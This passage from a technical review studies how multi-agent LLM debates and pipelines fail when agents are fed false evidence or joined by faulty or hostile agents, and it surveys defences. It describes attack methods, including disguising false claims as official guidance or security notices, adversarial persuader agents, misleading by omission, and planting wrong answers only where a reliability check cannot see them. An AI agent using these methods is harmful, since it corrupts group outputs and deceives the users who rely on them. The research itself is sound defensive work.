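| Misled agents | Separate vote | Debate, then vote | Debate, last speaker decides |
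|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 86.8% | 88.6% | 89.5% |
| 1 of 3 | 84.8% | 73.1% | 65.2% |
| 2 of 3 | 38.6% | 52.6% | 51.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 30.1% | 43.0% | 43.0% |

With one misled agent, the score fell by 2 points when agents voted separately and by more than 15 when they debated. The drop was larger in the debate because agents with clean inputs gave up correct answers that would have won the vote. With two misled agents, the debate did better than the vote.

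The next table gives the difference for every model and task, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean a debate followed by a vote beat the exposure-matched baseline. An asterisk marks differences that remain significant after correcting for the study's 72 comparisons.

| Task | Model | 1 misled | 2 misled | 3 misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Llama 3.3 | −4 | −1 | +6 |
| Factual | GLM-4.7 | +1 | +19* | +18* |
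| Factual | GPT-OSS | 0 | +13 | +11* |
| Moral | Llama 3.3 | −7 | +21* | +11 |
| Moral | GLM-4.7 | −7 | +21* | +24* |
| Moral | GPT-OSS | −12* | +14 | +13* |
| Common sense | Llama 3.3 | −8* | −7 | −7 |
| Common sense | GLM-4.7 | −2 | +14* | +5 |
| Common sense | GPT-OSS | −6 | +12* | +10* |

With one misled agent, debate was never significantly better than separate voting. It was worse on moral judgments for all three models, though only one of those differences remained significant after the correction. When the last speaker decided, debate scored 15 to 20 points below the vote on the moral questions, and all three differences remained significant after the correction.

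When most agents were misled, debate raised scores by up to 24 points over the baseline under voting and up to 29 under consensus. Llama was the main exception. On common-sense questions, it did worse after debating no matter how many agents were misled, and on factual questions it clearly improved only when all three were. Three misled agents still scored 16 to 45 points lower after debating than a single agent that had read no passage.

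Which decision rule did better also depended on how many agents saw the misleading evidence. With one, voting beat the last-speaker rule by 7 to 13 points on moral questions. With three, the last-speaker rule matched voting or beat it by up to 9 points. Users seldom know how many agents have read something false, so it is hard for them to choose a rule on this basis.

### Whether discussion deserves the credit

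The debate and the baseline vote had the same number of misled agents, but a debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for the vote. Extra votes alone don't explain the recovery, because on the moral and common-sense questions a vote of 15 misled samples was at most 1.5 points more accurate than a vote of three. But the debaters also had several chances to reconsider, and an agent working alone might have benefited as much from the same chances.

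The prompts also placed the false passage differently. In the baseline it came at the end, right after the question, while in the debate it was part of the role description and came before the other agents' messages. That difference alone may have reduced the passage's influence in the debate.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with a reflection condition, in which agents get the same number of turns on the same question but never see each other's answers. The study tested three small open models on 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety. Debate was about 1 percentage point more accurate than the initial vote for two of the models, and the gain for the third was too small to distinguish from chance. But all three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after debating than after reflecting alone. The study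 planted no false evidence, so debate can increase false consensus even when no agent has been deliberately misled.

### How the error spread

Becker and colleagues also found that when one agent was misled, it gave the intended wrong answer in its first turn in 30–64% of debates. In those debates, it disagreed with a given clean agent 50–93% of the time, while clean agents disagreed with each other 7–39% of the time.

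However, the misled agent was less persuasive each time it disagreed with a clean one. The clean agent adopted its answer by the next turn in 10–32% of cases, compared with 26–71% when the disagreement was with another clean agent. Part of this gap arose because the other clean agent was usually right. From the second turn to the third, the two rates did not clearly differ.

GPT-OSS on WinoGrande shows how frequent disagreement can outweigh weak persuasion. The chance that a given clean agent switched to the other's answer was:

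- misled agent: 0.71 × 0.28 = 0.20
- clean agent: 0.07 × 0.71 = 0.05

In each line, the first number is how often the two disagreed and the second is how often a disagreement led to adoption. The misled agent persuaded four times as large a share of its listeners, although each disagreement was less than half as likely to lead to adoption. The study's totals of 0.39 and 0.05 switches per debate make the gap look larger because they include two listeners for the misled agent and one for the clean agent.

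The answers of clean and misled agents also became more similar. On moral questions, the share of clean agents giving the wrong answer rose from 16% in the first turn to 26–31% in the third, while the share of misled agents giving it fell from 53–64% to 31–47%. Using the midpoint of each range, about 30% of all agents were wrong in the first turn and 32% in the third.

This is close to the martingale in *Debate or Vote*, where discussion pulls agents towards their average without making the average more accurate. It would explain why debate hurts a clean majority, by shrinking its lead, and helps a clean minority. It can't explain the recovery with three misled agents, because there was no clean agent to pull them back. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses both the martingale and a rival theory in which debate can beat the first vote under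 certain conditions. MINT contains results that fit each theory.

When most agents had not received misleading evidence, they won mainly by outvoting the misled agents. In five-agent debates on WinoGrande, only 10–36% of the misled agents that started with a wrong answer had switched to the right one by their last turn.

Speaking order seemed to matter a great deal. Clean agents adopted the misled agent's answer in 24–62% of disagreements when it spoke last and 0–17% when it spoke first. Some of this difference may come from how the study measures adoption. When the misled agent speaks first, the others read its proposal before giving their own first answers, so those who still disagree have already resisted it once, whereas agents who answer before it speaks have not yet read its claim. A misled agent that speaks last is still a clear danger under the last-speaker rule, because its answer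 becomes the group's.

The agents' written arguments do not reliably show what changed their minds. Batra and colleagues made agents choose an answer immediately after reading the other agents' answers. Among Qwen3.5-9B agents that changed their answer in a debate, 65.4% had already settled on the new one before writing any reasoning, compared with 22.3% of those that changed while reflecting alone. To test whether an argument persuaded an agent, a tester should therefore remove the argument and rerun the debate.

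Accurate information could also spread. On WinoGrande, one agent with a true, relevant passage produced 48–81% of the gain from three such agents, while one agent with a false passage produced only 25–28% of the loss from three. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of true passages, because accuracy was already high and three true passages could add only 5 to 8 points. Becker and colleagues also ran no separate votes with true passages, so it is unclear from this result whether the benefit spread through discussion or voting.

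### A one-sentence warning

The simplest defence tested was a sentence in every agent's instructions warning that extra information "may be unreliable or incorrect" and telling agents to check it against their own knowledge and the task.

When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by 4 to 18 percentage points under voting and by up to 28 under consensus. Only the 4-point gain, for Llama on factual questions, could easily be due to chance. Much of the accuracy loss remained. On moral questions, for example, GPT-OSS rose from 42% to 56%, compared with 89% without the passage. The warning helped less when only one agent was misled. Under voting, the gain was clear only for GPT-OSS on moral and common-sense questions and for Llama on common-sense questions. Under consensus, it was clear for all three models on common-sense questions and for GPT-OSS on moral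 and factual questions.

When agents read true passages or none, the warning changed accuracy under voting by between −6 and +3 points, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. A real loss is still possible. When all three GLM-4.7 agents read a true passage on factual questions, the warning lowered accuracy by an estimated 6 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 15 to a gain of 3. Those passages had raised accuracy by 15 points, so the warning may have removed two-fifths of their benefit. Under consensus, the warning lowered GLM-4.7's accuracy on common-sense questions by 7 points when there was no passage, and that interval excluded zero.

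When all three agents read the passage and voted, the warning raised scores by about 13 points if the passage was false and lowered them by about 2 if it was true, averaged over the nine combinations of model and task. At those rates, the warning would raise the overall average once more than roughly one passage in eight was false. The threshold would be higher for ordinary misinformation, because the 13-point gain comes from passages chosen because they misled models.

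This is a better tradeoff than Basta and colleagues got by telling models to stand firm, which also made them reject many correct objections. But true passages hardly helped the debaters on moral questions, so ignoring them there did almost no harm.

### A verifier that came too late

The second defence was an extra agent that read the whole debate before the final vote. It listed every claim that the question did not support and rated each as plausible or doubtful, but gave no answer of its own. The other agents saw this list when they stated their final answers and voted.

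The verifier changed 2–25% of final answers without clearly improving accuracy for any model or task. On moral questions, it lowered accuracy by 7 points for Llama and 8 for GLM-4.7. Becker and colleagues tested it only with one misled agent and a false passage, so how much harm it might do when the context is true is unknown.

They blame the timing, since the list arrived after the agents had worked out their solutions. The instructions may also have contributed. A short question supports very few claims, so a correct fact that an agent remembered would be listed alongside the false one, and the verifier could separate them only by judging their plausibility. A verifier that could consult a dataset would have a better basis for telling them apart.

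### What carries over to causal analysis

MINT has no causal tasks, but its baseline applies to causal analysis unchanged, because any group of agents can be compared with the same agents voting separately. The risk of private exposure also applies, because the causal systems that Bazgir and colleagues survey rely on text too. Some question-answering systems are designed to create private exposure. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), each agent reads a different document, some of the documents are false, and the agents revise their answers after reading a summary of the previous round. Comparing the revised answers with a separate vote by the same agents would show what the revisions add.

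Restricting what agents may decide would not fully protect the analysis from misleading evidence. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues that agents should never supply arrows in a causal graph or causal conclusions, leaving these to data, explicit assumptions, formal methods and human experts. But agents would still retrieve context and explain each method's assumptions, such as the assumption that treatment was randomly assigned.

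The effects may differ in size when agents have the patient records. MINT's agents could check a false passage only against their own knowledge, whereas agents with the records can count how many treated patients were severe cases. This could make discussion more useful, because an agent given no misleading evidence can offer a count that the others can check.

Distrust could also do more harm in the patient analysis, which depends on a true statement that staff recorded severity before treatment. The records can't confirm this statement, so if a warning makes an agent suspicious of all text, the agent might reject it along with the false one.

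Becker and colleagues did not test groups of different models, speaking orders that change, or passages written by people. These gaps also apply to causal work.

### A proposed test with the 1,000 patients

The following is a proposed test, not a result.

The tester simulates 200 groups of patients with different diseases and numbers. In each group, severity confounds the treatment effect, and the raw and adjusted effects have opposite signs, such as −14 and +10. Three agents receive the records and the true statement about when staff recorded severity. None, one, two or all three also read a false note that a computer assigned treatment at random.

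At each level of exposure, the agents work in three ways: they vote separately, debate and then vote, or reflect alone for as many turns as the debate lasts and then vote. They vote on the sign of the effect, so small differences between estimates don't split the vote. The note appears in the same place in every prompt, and the tester randomly assigns the misled agents' speaking positions.

| Agents who read the note | Possible outcome | What it would show |
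|---|---|---|
| None | Debate and vote find the right sign equally often | Discussion neither helps nor hurts with clean inputs |
| One | Debate and vote both stay accurate | Two clean agents are enough, and discussion adds no protection |
| One | Debate is less accurate than the vote | Discussion spreads the false note to clean agents |
| Two | Debate is more accurate than the vote and reflection | The clean agent's messages help the misled agents recover |
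| Two | All three methods usually get the sign wrong | The clean agent is outvoted and can't persuade the others |
| Three | Debate and reflection both beat the vote equally | More time to think exposes the note, with or without discussion |
| Three | Debate beats both the vote and reflection | Agents catch one another's mistake although all of them read the note |

Before running any groups, the tester should confirm that the note misleads a single agent. Adjusting for severity does no harm in a randomised trial, so a careful agent might adjust out of habit and report +10 even if it believed the note, leaving the tester with no error to follow.

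The tester should also log the agents' messages. If misled agents switch to the adjusted effect only after someone points out that severe cases are overrepresented among the treated, and do not switch when the tester deletes that remark, then they switched because of the data.

To measure the harm a warning does, the tester needs a second set of patients whose treatment was random. The raw and adjusted effects would then be nearly equal, so even an agent that wrongly distrusted the note would report about the right number. The harm would be false abstentions, in which agents refuse to call the effect causal because an unrecorded confounder might exist.

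Another version could replace the note with the false claim that nurses recorded severity a week after treatment began. The clean agents would have a statement that contradicts it, but no count in the records could show which is true. If debate corrected the note about randomisation but not this one, that would suggest that debate helps by getting agents to check the records. Agents that noticed the contradiction should report that the sign of the effect depends on when the nurses recorded severity.

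## Testing with a faulty or hostile agent

The previous section covered agents misled by false inputs. An agent with accurate inputs can still give the group wrong answers, either because it is unreliable or because someone has set it up to deceive.

### Three kinds of bad agent

| Bad agent | What it does with the 1,000 patients | How testers simulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Makes random mistakes | Misreads a different number each time, so its wrong answers scatter | Insert errors into a set share of its messages |
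| Is consistently wrong | Never adjusts for severity and always reports −14 | Rewrite its instructions, or use a weaker model |
| Argues for a chosen wrong answer | Defends −14 and rebuts anyone who says +10 | Assign it the answer and tell it to persuade the others |

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, built two tools for making an agent faulty. One inserts errors into the agent's messages and lets the tester set the share of messages affected and the share of lines with errors in each. The other rewrites the agent's role so that it keeps doing its job but makes mistakes that are hard to notice. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) used weaker models as the faulty agents and compared accuracy before and after six rounds of discussion. Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration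 Attack*, gave one debater a wrong answer and reminded it every round to keep that answer.

Testers count lost accuracy, adoption of the false claim and false consensus. Lost accuracy alone can mislead, because a bad agent does damage just by voting. Suppose four honest agents are each right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, and a fifth joins them to answer yes-or-no questions:

| Fifth agent | Majority is right |
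|---|---|
| Honest, right 80% of the time | 94% |
| Guesses at random | 90% |
| Always wrong, but persuades nobody | 82% |
| Always wrong, and talks the others down to 70% | 65% |

In the last row, 12 of the 29 lost points come from the bad agent's vote and 17 from its influence on the other agents. The exposure-matched baseline separates these effects because it lets the bad agent vote without communicating with the others.

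### Adoption and spread in *From Spark to Fire*

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise definitions of adoption and false consensus. An agent adopts a false claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion depends on it. For example, an agent that reads the false note about randomisation and writes "58% is below 72%, so stop the treatment" has adopted the note without mentioning it, but quoting the note to reject it does not count as adoption. The group reaches a false consensus when the share of agents adopting the claim rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds.

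Their model of spread resembles a model of an epidemic. If s<sub>i</sub>(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t, then:

s<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = (1 − δ) s<sub>i</sub>(t) + (1 − s<sub>i</sub>(t)) × [1 − Π<sub>j</sub> (1 − β s<sub>j</sub>(t))]

The product runs over the agents j whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that one such agent passes the claim on in a round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. For five agents that all read one another's messages, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. An agent that reads messages from one agent holding the claim then has a 37% chance of adopting it in the next round, and one that reads messages from four has a chance of 1 − 0.63⁴ = 84%. Because δ is so small, hardly any agent drops the claim after adopting it.

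Xie and colleagues derive a warning rule from the model. It predicts that a small error will grow if βρ > δ, where ρ (the spectral radius) depends on how the agents are connected. For n agents, ρ is n − 1 if everyone reads everyone and √(n − 1) if all messages pass through one central agent. For a one-way chain, ρ is 0 and the rule predicts no growth, because it detects only errors that feed back on themselves. Yet in their own five-agent chain, the planted text reached 92% of the agents.

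The planted text in that experiment was a meaningless codeword, so the fitted values also describe how agents copy text more than what they believe. On logs of real attacks, the model's estimate of the share of agents affected was typically off by about 17 percentage points.

### One false claim at the centre or the edge

Xie and colleagues measured how a plausible but outdated notice about a data source spread in working systems by putting it into the first agent's instructions. They tested groups of agents built with six popular frameworks. In five, every agent ended up adopting the notice, and in the sixth, 89% did. Some groups included a reviewer, which didn't stop the spread.

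In two frameworks where a central agent directs the others, they compared starting points:

| Framework | False claim starts at the central agent | False claim starts at a peripheral agent |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% infected | 15.9% infected |
| LangGraph | 100% infected | 9.7% infected |

A peripheral agent's claim can reach the others only through the central agent, which explains much of the gap. But a LangGraph worker acts only when the central agent calls on it, so some of the planted claims may never have entered the conversation.

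The way a false claim was presented also mattered. In a further test on data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge, a bare false claim in a message corrupted the final output in under 12% of runs in almost every setting. When the claim resembled official guidance or an urgent security notice, the rate rose to 77–100% in five frameworks and 32–52% in CrewAI. CrewAI and LangGraph connect their agents in the same pattern, so communication structure alone doesn't predict the damage.

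Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. As evidence, they report that a correction at step 2 came after 1.0 rounds of contaminated work and a correction at step 6 came after 3.9 rounds. But that count would grow with any delay, even if late corrections worked perfectly.

### Recording where each claim came from

Their defence sits between the agents and keeps a record of every claim, its source and what it depends on. It handles each message in four steps:

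1. Split the message into single claims.
2. Compare each claim with those already confirmed. Pass on claims that follow from them, and mark contradictions for return.
3. Label the remaining claims unverified, or look them up, depending on the mode. "Speed" looks up none, "Balanced" only those from influential agents, and "Strict" all of them.
4. Send a message with rejected claims back to its author with the conflicting evidence, and release the rest.

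The table covers three frameworks. The "Disguised" column averages each framework's published results for attacks that resembled guidance or a security notice.

| Defence | Output not corrupted, all attacks | Output not corrupted, disguised attacks | Output usable and not corrupted | Tokens per usable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 6% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Speed | 89% | 86% | 88% | 21,227 |
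| Balanced | 93% | 90% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 93% | 57,610 |

Some results were weaker than the averages. In LangGraph, Speed mode protected only 58.3% of runs against false guidance. A rival defence that screens whole messages kept 79% of outputs uncorrupted, but only 11% were both uncorrupted and usable, because the defence often stopped the work altogether.

Detecting false claims achieved almost nothing unless the system also blocked them. When the researchers kept the checks but removed the step that sends claims back, 3.1% of runs escaped corruption, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

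The lookups relied on a knowledge base that the researchers built themselves, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. A new dataset has no such knowledge base. Speed mode doesn't need one, but it can reject only claims that contradict those already confirmed.

### Misleading advice about pressure loss and beams

*Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* (Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to effect estimation, since its main tasks have numerical answers that depend on choosing the right formula. The study paired a leader agent with an advisor whose job was to mislead it. Both agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and each condition had at least 30 trials.

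The main problem was the pressure loss in a pipe 10 metres long and 0.1 metres wide, with water flowing at 0.01 metres per second:

pressure loss = f × (length / diameter) × density × speed² / 2

For slow, smooth flow, the friction factor f is 64 divided by the Reynolds number, which is about 1,000 here, so f is about 0.064. The answer is 0.064 × 100 × 1,000 × 0.0001 / 2 = 0.32 pascals. The advisor claimed that f is always 25 divided by the Reynolds number, which gives 0.125 pascals.

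The leader accepted the wrong answer in 43% of trials, rejected it in 47% and reached no decision in the rest, even though its instructions included a warning about misleading advice. Without the warning, it accepted the wrong answer every time. Removing an instruction to be concise raised the rejection rate to as much as 87%, possibly because the leader then worked out its own solution before receiving the advice.

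Subtle errors did more harm than obvious ones. In a second problem, the leader had to calculate how far a beam bends under a load. The leader gave the wrong answer in fewer than 10% of trials when the advisor used the formula for a beam of the wrong shape, but in significantly more when the advisor swapped the beam's height and width. For a beam twice as tall as it is wide, that swap makes the predicted bending four times too large.

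Speaking order mattered too. The leader was never misled when a helpful advisor spoke before a misleading one, but it was misled in 30% of trials when the order was reversed, though the paper elsewhere gives 46.7% for the same arrangement. Hiding who had said what was especially harmful in a group with two misleading advisors, one of whom spoke first. In that group, 77% of trials went wrong, compared with 27% when the advisors were numbered. The *Debate or Vote* prompt hides the same information because its labels are identical.

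The stronger leaders, GPT-4o and o3-mini, never accepted the false friction factor. But GPT-4o gave the correct answer only 62% of the time, so a tester who counted only rejections would have overrated it.

### A persuasive agent, and what "10–40%" means

*When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) reports that one persuasive agent lowered a debating group's accuracy by 10–40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. The abstract doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or percentages of the starting value. If accuracy started at 80%, a 40% drop would leave it at 40% under the first reading and 48% under the second.

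Amayuelas and colleagues report almost the same range, "10% to almost 40%". They mean percentage points, since they subtract one accuracy from another and print a difference of 0.076 as 7.6%. Both studies also tried similar ways of making the adversary more convincing, so the newer figures are probably percentage points too, but this is not confirmed.

The 2024 experiment put one adversary among three debaters for three rounds, on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. The table shows the change between the first and last rounds, in percentage points, across the four subjects. The adversary already voted in the first round, so these changes reflect what happened in the discussion.

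| Model | Change in the group's accuracy | Change in agreement with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −20 to −30 | +28 to +40 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12 to −25 | +33 to +43 |
| GPT-4o | −6 to +9 | −10 to −5 |

Choosing the most convincing of several arguments increased GPT-3.5's loss on the misconception questions from 26 to 32 points. Warning models about a possible adversary helped most of them, but not all.

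A hostile agent can disrupt a group without persuading it. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), one to four hostile agents joined eight honest copies of Qwen3-14B that had to agree on a common value. The hostile agents mostly prevented agreement and rarely led to a wrong one. A debate that ends in a majority vote usually returns an answer, so the same disruption is more likely to reduce accuracy there.

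### Why two rankings of group structures disagree

Huang and colleagues compared three structures, using two existing systems for each, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. With one faulty agent, average scores on a 0–100 scale fell by 23.7 points in chains, 10.5 in flat groups (where agents talk to one another as equals) and 5.5 in hierarchies. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, so the ranking of the structures is more reliable than the sizes of the losses.

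Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, found a different ranking of group structures. They damaged, delayed or deleted messages between honest agents doing web, software and office tasks with three recent open-weight models. Flat groups still completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for chains and 3.2% for hierarchies.

The 2024 and 2026 hierarchies worked differently. In the 2024 hierarchies, several agents attempted the same task and a senior agent compared their results. In the 2026 hierarchy, a supervisor relied on one worker's report. The 2026 flat group had a second route that delivered the worker's original evidence to the deciding agent, and most of its advantage appeared when there were faults in the handover between them. In both studies, the most robust structure gave the final agent either several results to compare or original evidence to fall back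 on.

A second route protects against a lost message but not against a worker whose evidence is wrong, because both routes would carry the same error. If the analyst in the patient example is faulty, the 2024 kind of redundancy, in which a second agent does the adjustment independently, is more useful.

The losses also depended on the task. Faulty agents lowered scores by 22.6 points on computer code and 9.9 on mathematics, but only 4.7 on translation. Losses in causal analysis are probably closer to those in code and mathematics, because one wrong step can reverse the answer.

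Stronger models didn't always help. Rewriting one agent's role to make it faulty lowered the GPT-3.5 groups' scores by 11.4 points and the GPT-4o groups' scores by 18.2. In the GPT-4o groups, the faulty agent also ran on the stronger model and was better at following its instructions to make subtle mistakes. The Hamburg test upgraded only the leader, which helps explain why the upgrade looked so effective there.

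Huang and colleagues also tested two repairs. They told every agent to challenge the messages it received, and they added an inspector that corrected messages. In one coding chain, a faulty agent had cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two repairs together raised it to 75.0. The inspector was always honest, but a hostile one would be in a position to do more damage than any other agent in the group.

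### Whether more agents or more rounds help

Adding honest agents dilutes a bad agent's vote. If each honest agent is right 80% of the time and one agent is always wrong, the majority vote is right 64% of the time in a group of three, 82% in a group of five and 90% in a group of seven. Adding rounds of discussion does not dilute the bad agent's vote, and it gives a persuasive agent more chances to speak.

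| Study | More agents | More rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Amayuelas and colleagues | Accuracy rose from two agents to six, but still fell during the debate by a similar proportion | No recovery in up to nine rounds |
| Kraidia and colleagues | No reliable protection | No reliable protection |
| Wiesmeier and colleagues | No clear trend, and groups with five or six advisors often reached no decision | Not varied |
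| Huang and colleagues | Not varied | Failed coding tasks took more rounds (11.6) than solved ones (8.9) |
| *Can AI Agents Agree?* | Larger groups agreed less often, even with no hostile agent | Not varied |

Most of the disagreement is about the number of agents, and it comes from how each group reaches its answer. Under a majority vote, each added honest agent counts against the adversary. In the Hamburg groups, one leader decides, so adding advisors mostly gives the leader more text to reconcile. When all agents must agree, each added agent is another one to convince.

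None of the studies found that extra rounds reliably undo the damage. The coding result is the weakest evidence for this, since hard problems take longer anyway.

### No test yet on a causal task

None of these experiments used causal discovery or effect estimation. The closest tasks are the Hamburg calculations and the data analysis in *From Spark to Fire*, which its researchers do not present as causal. Vamosi and Forkert did use causal questions in the CRAwDAD debates, but both debaters were honest. Tree-Query uses hostile critics only to measure confidence in an answer.

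A causal test would need a hostile agent that misleads using only true statements. In the patient example, such an agent could argue for an effect of −14 percentage points by reporting that 58% of treated patients and 72% of untreated patients recovered, while leaving out severity. Both figures are correct, so a defence that checks claims one at a time would confirm them.

Omissions are hard to notice in other work too. When Zhou and colleagues removed part of a message's content, 76% of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign of a problem. A tester should therefore run one version where the hostile agent invents a fact and another where it only omits one, then record whether any honest agent asks how sick the treated patients were.

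## Checking causal claims against data and withholding weak ones

The remedies described so far, such as warnings about unreliable context, records of where claims came from and repairs guided by REPA, mostly work on the agents' own text. Other remedies use evidence from outside the discussion, or withhold the answer when there isn't enough evidence.

A check has to change what the system does next, because agents often fail to act on evidence they already have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces the faults in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In most of the runs, the log already contained evidence that would have stopped the error, but no agent used it. In a third of the runs, agents noticed a fault but never undid its effects.

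### CauTion: giving the model a say only on disputed arrows

*CauTion* (2026) describes a system that lets statistical algorithms settle most of a causal graph and consults a language model about the rest. It works in five steps:

1. Three algorithms (PC, GES and CAMML, another score-based method) analyse the data. For each pair of variables, each algorithm votes for an arrow in one direction, an arrow in the other, a line without a direction, or no link.
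2. If all three vote for the same arrow, or all three vote for no link, CauTion keeps that result. All other pairs are disputed.
3. CauTion asks the language model about up to 30 agreed pairs and scores its answers against the algorithms' verdicts. It scores each algorithm against the majority of the others.
4. For each disputed pair, it combines the algorithms' votes with the model's answer, weighted by these scores. It asks about direction twice, with the variables in opposite orders, and ignores the model if its answers conflict.
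5. If the graph contains a loop, the model may reverse or remove the loop's uncertain arrows. If that fails, CauTion deletes the arrow with the least support until no loop remains.

The model's weight is:

α = (m − 0.5)³ / ((m − 0.5)³ + (s − 0.5)³)

Here m is the model's estimated accuracy and s is the algorithms'. Any value below 0.5 counts as 0.5, the accuracy of guessing. If m is 0.7 and s is 0.8, α is 0.008 / 0.035 = 0.23. Suppose two of three equally accurate algorithms find a link and the model finds none. The score for a link is 0.77 × 2/3 = 0.51, which is just above 0.5, so the link stays. If m is 0.8 and s is 0.7, α is 0.77 and the score falls to 0.15, so the method follows the model's answer and drops the link.

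On Win95pts, a printer-diagnosis network with 76 variables, the algorithms agreed on 96.6% of pairs and were right on 99.6% of those. These figures are less impressive than they sound because the network has only 112 arrows among its 2,850 pairs, so answering "no link" every time would be right for 96% of pairs. On the Cancer graph, the algorithms agreed on only three of the ten pairs, which left three examples for judging the model.

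The next table gives average structural Hamming distances over five samples of 5,000 records. On every graph, GES was the best of the seven methods that used only data. CauTion also uses GES as a voter. All the methods with a language model used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Graph | True arrows | GES | Best rival with a language model | CauTion | CauTion's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
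| Insurance | 52 | 22 | 20 | 13 | 0.86 |
| Water | 66 | 47 | 42 | 39 | 0.59 |
| Alarm | 46 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 0.94 |
| Barley | 84 | 54 | 57 | 43 | 0.68 |
| Win95pts | 112 | 40 | 69 | 28 | 0.84 |

CauTion was best or tied for best every time. It used about 26,000 tokens on Win95pts, compared with 3 million for a rival method that queries every pair. All six graphs are public, so the model may have memorised parts of them. On Airport, a new 15-variable network that CauTion's developers built, CauTion's distance was 2, compared with 5 for the next-best methods. One of those, CAMML, uses no language model.

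On Water, only 92.7% of the verdicts the algorithms agreed on were right. If they agreed on about nine-tenths of Water's 496 pairs, roughly 33 of those verdicts were wrong, which would account for most of the final distance of 39. CauTion uses the model's answers about agreed pairs only to score the model, not to revise the verdicts, so it has almost no chance to correct these mistakes. In *Causal Discovery in the Wild*, Vo derives conditions under which a vote among discovery algorithms recovers the true graph, and the resulting guidance covers the algorithms' diversity as well as their number and competence. CauTion's three algorithms search in different ways but use the same data.

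CauTion's robustness test ran it with six language models, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 down to Llama 3.1 8B, and the results varied little. Another method gives the model a table of correlations and asks it for the whole graph. On Alarm, that method's distance from the true graph ranged from 13 to 562 depending on the model, while a graph with no arrows would score 46. The test is good evidence that CauTion tolerates weak models, but it doesn't show that CauTion tolerates deliberately wrong answers.

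CauTion scores the model on pairs where the algorithms agree, so a tester who made it give the opposite of the right answer on every pair would drive its weight to zero. But a tester could plant wrong answers only on disputed pairs, and the model would then pass the reliability check and keep its weight. At a weight of 0.77, it would decide whether a link exists for every disputed pair. A milder version of this problem may already occur without planted errors. Using the model's answers on all disputed pairs did worse than a simple majority of the algorithms on Alarm and Win95pts, probably because disputed pairs are harder than agreed ones.

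### MosaCD: safer rules for directing arrows

In *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and LLM priors*, Lyu, Turcan and colleagues (2025) change how a PC-style algorithm chooses the direction of its lines, whereas CauTion leaves its algorithms unchanged. Their method, MosaCD, keeps PC's lines and PC's record of which variables were held fixed when it separated each pair. A language model then proposes a direction for each line.

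An uncertain model sometimes picks whichever option comes first, so MosaCD repeats each question five times and varies the order of the answers. It keeps a direction only if the majority answer is the same in both orders, and drops any direction that contradicts the record or creates a loop. It then uses the surviving directions, called seeds, to orient other lines. Suppose X → Z is a seed, the line between Z and Y is undirected, and no line joins X and Y. The undirected line becomes Z → Y if PC held Z fixed to separate X from Y, and Y → Z otherwise.

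Where PC looks for colliders first, MosaCD starts from the seeds and gives priority to evidence that a variable is not a collider. Applying its rules to the two PC mistakes in the earlier Earthquake example, with a single seed, gives these F1 scores:

| PC's mistake in the first round | PC alone | Seed Burglary → Alarm (right) | Seed JohnCalls → Alarm (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds John's and Mary's calls independent | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
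| Finds Earthquake and Alarm independent | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.29 |

One correct seed repairs almost everything, although it can't restore the line that PC deleted in the second row. In the first row, a wrong seed reverses all four arrows. Screening seeds against PC's record can also reject correct ones. In the first row, it would reject Alarm → JohnCalls because the faulty test makes that direction look impossible.

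Lyu and colleagues prove that the directions are sound if the lines, the record and the seeds are all correct. They also report substantially higher accuracy than existing methods on 13 benchmark datasets. The proof doesn't cover false seeds, so a robustness test should include some, both on lines where the record contradicts them and on lines where it can't.

### CIVeX: act, experiment or abstain

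CauTion and MosaCD always return a graph, but *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) describes a program that can refuse. The program checks an agent's proposed action, such as adding an index to a database, and returns one of four verdicts. It starts from a causal graph fixed in advance and determines whether, given that graph, the action's effect can be calculated from the existing data.

- If the effect can be calculated, CIVeX estimates it and finds a lower bound that the true effect should exceed 95% of the time. It returns *execute* if the bound is at least zero and the action's cost is acceptable, and *reject* otherwise.
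- If the effect cannot be calculated, because the graph includes a hidden confounder, it returns *experiment* when the action is cheap and reversible, and *abstain* when it is not.

For the 1,000 patients with severity recorded, the adjusted effect is +10 percentage points with a standard error of 3.3. The lower bound is 10 − 1.645 × 3.3 = +4.6, so the verdict is to execute. If nobody recorded severity but the graph shows it as a hidden confounder, CIVeX would experiment or abstain. If the graph omits severity, CIVeX would treat the raw estimate of −14 points as the causal effect and reject a helpful treatment.

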